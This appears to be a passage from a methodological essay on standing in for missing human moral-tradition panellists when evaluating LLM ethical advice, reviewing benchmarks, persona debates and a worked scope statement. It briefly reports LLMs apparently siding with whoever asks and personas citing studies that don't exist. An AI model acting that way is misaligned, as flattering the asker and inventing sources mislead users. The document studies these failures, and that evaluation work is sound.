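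Evaluators can also test consistency across rewordings with little effort, but it is easy to overrate. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a small LLM, Gemma-4 4B, write competing arguments about these dilemmas, judge them itself, and train on its own preferences. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of highly ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% afterwards.

Its judgement didn't improve to match. On everyday disputes, it still sided with the narrator about as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%), and its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Evaluators should therefore change the narrator as well as the wording. If an LLM tells the daughter she may keep her job, then tells her brother that she should give it up, it is probably siding with whoever asks.

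Lazar describes a test of coherence, which is whether an LLM's judgements about different cases fit together. His team wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that give steadily stronger reasons to choose it. The LLM compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A coherent LLM should choose stronger versions more often. If it prefers two hours of care for a sick man to a museum donation, but prefers the donation to five hours of care, its preferences are incoherent. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

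An LLM could pass all of these tests and still give advice that every Confucian would reject. Without a panel, the organisers should mark the following as untested:

- whether people in each tradition could accept the verdict;
- whether the output gives each consideration enough weight;
- whether it interprets a tradition correctly, beyond quoting it accurately;
- whether it treats rival traditions fairly; and
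- how far panellists agree within or between traditions.

The results table should have the word "untested" in any cell without a panellist's score. An empty cell is easy to overlook, and an LLM's score there would look like a panellist's.

### Rubrics taken from a tradition's texts

Evaluators who can't recruit a tradition's experts may try to use its books instead. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven religious traditions and a secular one. It has 555 scenarios, each with guidance on what faithful advice would say. An LLM drafted this material from respected texts, under the direction of human authors. Two LLM judges then scored five models' advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion of that tradition would endorse).

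In one scenario, a practising Catholic must help decide whether her dying father should receive medical assistance in dying. GPT-5.6 Terra first explained the Church's objection and suggested palliative care, and scored +1. The user then asked it to set her faith aside. It answered in secular terms, gave great weight to her father's choice, and its score fell to −1.

The guidance makes that score predictable, but Catholics might not all agree with it. Some may think a counsellor who drops Church teaching on request has failed the user. Others may think she was entitled to ask for a secular view and got an honest one. A rubric settles this question before any Catholic has rated the answer.

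Competent reviewers audited the Sunni, Jewish and Catholic scenarios, but not those for the other five traditions. The sources are also narrower than the labels suggest. The Buddhist scenarios rest on the *Dhammapada*, a collection of short verses, and the Taoist ones on the *Tao Te Ching*. An evaluator could therefore claim that the advice matched guidance drawn from the *Dhammapada*, but not that Buddhists would approve of it.

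The team compared the advice that the authoritative texts of seven Protestant traditions give on the same everyday questions. The concrete advice was identical on 78% of them, and the benchmark kept only questions on which the traditions agreed. This is a sensible way to avoid misrepresenting a denomination, but it removes the questions on which a panel of Protestants would have been most informative.

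### *MoReBench-Theory*

Academic theories have rubrics of this kind too. Besides its main set, *MoReBench* includes *MoReBench-Theory*, which has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories. In each scenario, an LLM has to reason within the assigned theory. Philosophers wrote the criteria by reasoning solely within that theory, using definitions the team supplied.

| Theory | Average score of 14 models from 2025 | Standard deviation between models |
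|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 11.3 |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 14.6 |
| Contractarianism | 56.7 | 15.3 |

(Contractarianism, as *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to in a hypothetical bargain. The fifth theory is Scanlon's contractualism.)

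The gaps between the top two theories and the bottom two are statistically significant, but the test treats the models as the sample, not the scenarios. If the 30 virtue-ethics scenarios happened to be harder, or their criteria stricter, nearly every model would score lower on them and the difference would still be significant. The result shows that these models did worse on these virtue-ethics criteria, but it is weaker evidence that LLMs are worse at virtue ethics in general.

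The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of theory. Qwen3-235B scored 74.7 on virtue ethics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9. An evaluator who replaced a missing Aristotelian with an LLM could get a very different stand-in depending on the model she used.

Current models may do better, but no later results on *MoReBench-Theory* seem to be public, and the project's website lists its leaderboard as "coming soon". Zhu and Lazar report scores of 70 to 73 for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the main benchmark, which doesn't assign a theory. Those scores depend partly on how the human experts worded their criteria.

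The checklists in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* produced a different order. GPT-5 averaged 92.6 on deontological criteria, 89.1 on virtue-ethical ones and 85.0 on utilitarian ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 also scored lowest on the utilitarian checklist. These scores aren't comparable with those on *MoReBench-Theory*, but they are a reason not to conclude that LLMs are generally best at utilitarian reasoning.

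LLMs may also be less reliable at marking theory-specific criteria. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) trained a cheaper judge to reproduce GPT-5's yes-or-no marks. It matched 87% of GPT-5's marks on the main benchmark but only 69% on *MoReBench-Theory*. If half the criteria were met, guessing would match 50%. Both judges are LLMs, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a Kantian would have given the same marks.

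### LLMs do worst where people disagree

A panel is most useful on questions that divide people. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs reproduce such divisions. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge whether someone behaved badly, and had an LLM rewrite them to make them harder to recognise. They asked each LLM for as many judgements as people had given, and compared the percentage of human and LLM judgements that found the behaviour acceptable. If 60% of people and 90% of an LLM's answers judge it acceptable, the gap is 0.30.

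| | All dilemmas | Dilemmas that split people almost evenly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| A "council" of several companies' models | 0.22 | about 0.30 |

All the approaches did well where nearly everybody agreed. This is partly because an LLM that always gives the same verdict will be off by 0.05 if it sides with a 95% majority and by 0.50 if people are evenly split, even if its judgement is equally good in both cases. But such an LLM is still a poor substitute for a divided panel.

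The LLMs also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of those the LLMs mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. Giving the LLMs an age and a gender to imitate did not close the gap in verdicts.

Russo and colleagues report that supplying profiles of the values people mention on each topic improved alignment by 64.3%. But those profiles came from real people's comments, so evaluators can't build them for a tradition whose members they haven't been able to ask.

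Reddit users are not a panel drawn from several moral traditions. The LLMs included GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, which are now old, and newer models may reproduce disagreement better.

An LLM that gives balanced answers may not be a balanced judge. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five LLMs questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas. The LLMs were fairly neutral when they answered for themselves and could choose "debatable", but they took sides much more often when they judged short arguments for each side or the outcome of a debate between two LLMs.

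Taking a side isn't always a fault here, because one argument may have been better and the judges did give weight to reasoning and presentation. The debates are more worrying because judges tended to keep their initial stance regardless of which LLMs were debating. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a debate will correct an LLM's bias.

### LLMs in the panellists' seats

The most direct proxy is an LLM that plays a Kantian or a Catholic. In ADEPT, for example, several LLM personas hold a committee meeting. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes two debates about which patients should get scarce ventilators. Each debate had six personas, four of which were in both. The other two were a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist in the first debate, and a Kantian and a legal specialist in the second.

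| Persona in both debates | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery to break ties | Lottery to break ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Move ventilators as prognoses change | Lottery to break ties |
| Consequentialist | Move ventilators as prognoses change | Lottery to break ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery to break ties | Never withdraw a ventilator for another patient |

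The lottery won by four votes to two both times, yet three of these four personas changed their votes. The nurse did so after the legal specialist explained the risks of withdrawing a ventilator, and a real nurse might do the same. But the post describes only one debate for each line-up, and the personas might also have changed their votes if the first line-up had debated twice. Running each line-up twenty times would show how much of the change came from who was in the line-up.

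Some personas cited studies that don't exist. The post also raises the question of who should decide whether a persona represents its intended view. It recommends using ADEPT to explore disagreements, not as a source of correct answers.

Training can give an LLM a more lasting ethical character than a prompt can. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, to give safe answers in line with a consequentialist, deontological, virtue-ethical or "subordinate" set of principles. They asked whether each copy would endorse statements typical of each outlook. The consequentialist and virtue-ethical copies scored the maximum of 8 for fitting their own outlook better than the alternatives. The deontological copy scored 6 and the subordinate one 4.

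This suggests that training on a theory's principles can carry over to its characteristic beliefs. But the deontological items include the statement that people should do their duty without considering the consequences, which many Kantians would call a caricature. The test also didn't ask the models to rate anyone's reasoning, so it is weak evidence of whether the deontological copy would score an answer to the daughter as a Kantian would.

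Two more studies provide evidence that imitations flatten the people they imitate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research by Takemoto using dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. Larger LLMs agreed with people's overall preferences but expressed them in an exaggerated, almost deterministic way. Kadous and colleagues cite a Catholic case study by Karr and others in which LLMs turned distinct theological claims into general perspectives.

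Flattening would distort a panel's statistics. Suppose an evaluator runs the same LLM three times as a Confucian and three times as a Kantian. The three answers in each set may be almost identical because the same model produced them. Any difference between the two sets will then look large compared with the disagreement within each, and the evaluator will report a sharp divergence between traditions. If real Confucians disagreed about the answer, a human panel might show no such divergence.

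The personas can also share habits that make them agree too much. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues assigned their model five ethical frameworks during training. The model developed much the same commanding style in all five, and 86% of the measured style changes went in the same direction under every framework. Kantian vocabulary became less common when the model argued as a Kantian, falling from 21.9 to 18.9 words per 1,000. If such personas rated outputs, a shared preference for that style could be mistaken for agreement between traditions.

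### What proxies are good for

Proxies for a panel are cheap. *MoReBench* reports that its chosen LLM judge cost $1.91 to run on 7,176 answer-criterion pairs. Proxies are also easier to inspect than a panel meeting, since ADEPT stores every prompt, reply and vote. Evaluators can repeat a test whenever a company releases a new model, which they could rarely afford to do with twelve experts.

On some shared items, an LLM may agree with experts nearly as well as another expert does. When the larger Gemma-4 31B judged the general quality of arguments, its rank correlations with three human experts were 0.45 to 0.47, compared with about 0.43 to 0.55 between the experts themselves. These results support using an LLM to help check an argument's general quality, but the experts weren't judging from within moral traditions.

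A safer use of LLM personas is to pilot the rating form before experts see it. The pilot can reveal that "accurately" is ambiguous or that two items measure the same thing. Finding such flaws this way takes the organisers an afternoon and doesn't use up the panellists' goodwill.

Personas can also help to find questions that deserve an expert's time, as long as the organisers don't rely on them alone. Suppose that 80 of 200 candidate questions are contested, and that the personas disagree about 60, including 45 of the contested ones. Experts who looked only at those 60 would find 75% worth using, compared with 40% of the full list. But they would miss the other 35 contested questions, on which the personas all agreed. If experts also checked 20 of the remaining 140 at random, they should find about five contested questions, which the organisers could use to estimate how many the screening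 had missed.

Evaluators can test a proxy by comparing its ratings with those of real panellists, but the result may not hold for traditions that have no panellists. A persona that predicts the ratings of three Kantians could still mispredict those of Confucians, and nobody can check this without Confucian panellists. The automated Overton benchmark also showed that predicting a few missing ratings is easier than replacing a whole set. The organisers should report any proxy's scores separately, with the model's name, and leave them out of the panel's averages.

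### A worked example

Suppose the organisers plan a panel of three Kantians, three utilitarians, three Confucians and three Catholics, who will rate 60 outputs. The Catholics all withdraw before rating begins, and so do two of the Confucians. Following their contingency plan, the organisers publish this scope statement:

> The organisers planned to have three experts from each of four traditions rate 60 outputs, but only three Kantians, three utilitarians and one Confucian did so, and no Catholic took part. The results show how closely the three Kantians agreed with one another, how closely the three utilitarians did, and how far the two groups differed. They do not show that Kantians and utilitarians differ in general. The ratings in the column headed "One Confucian scholar" show where she differed from the other panellists, not what Confucians in general think, and the panel averages exclude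 them. Catholic judgements of these outputs are untested, and "No panellist objected" means only that none of these seven people did. An LLM playing a Catholic theologian helped to choose the questions, but the results include no ratings from it. The organisers fixed the rules behind these limits on 2 March, before they invited anyone, and rating began on 4 May.

The averages leave out the Confucian because, if each tradition had equal weight, her personal habits would count as much as the combined views of three Kantians. Her scores still need their own column so that readers know she objected.

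The organisers can also publish what would lift each limit:

| Limit | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|
| One scholar provides all the Confucian ratings | Two more Confucian experts rate the same outputs without seeing any earlier scores |
| Catholic judgements are untested | Three Catholic experts do the same |
| The difference between Kantians and utilitarians applies only to these six people | A second group of each, recruited in the same way, shows a similar difference |

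The new panellists should meet the original recruitment criteria, and the organisers should decide how many to recruit before they start. Otherwise they could stop as soon as someone agreed with the first Confucian. They should also keep the 60 outputs, because the company may have changed or withdrawn the LLM by the time a Catholic is free to take part.

Once two more Confucians have rated the outputs, the first limit no longer applies, whatever ratings they give. If both accept an answer that the first scholar rejected, the organisers can report that the Confucians on the panel disagree about it.
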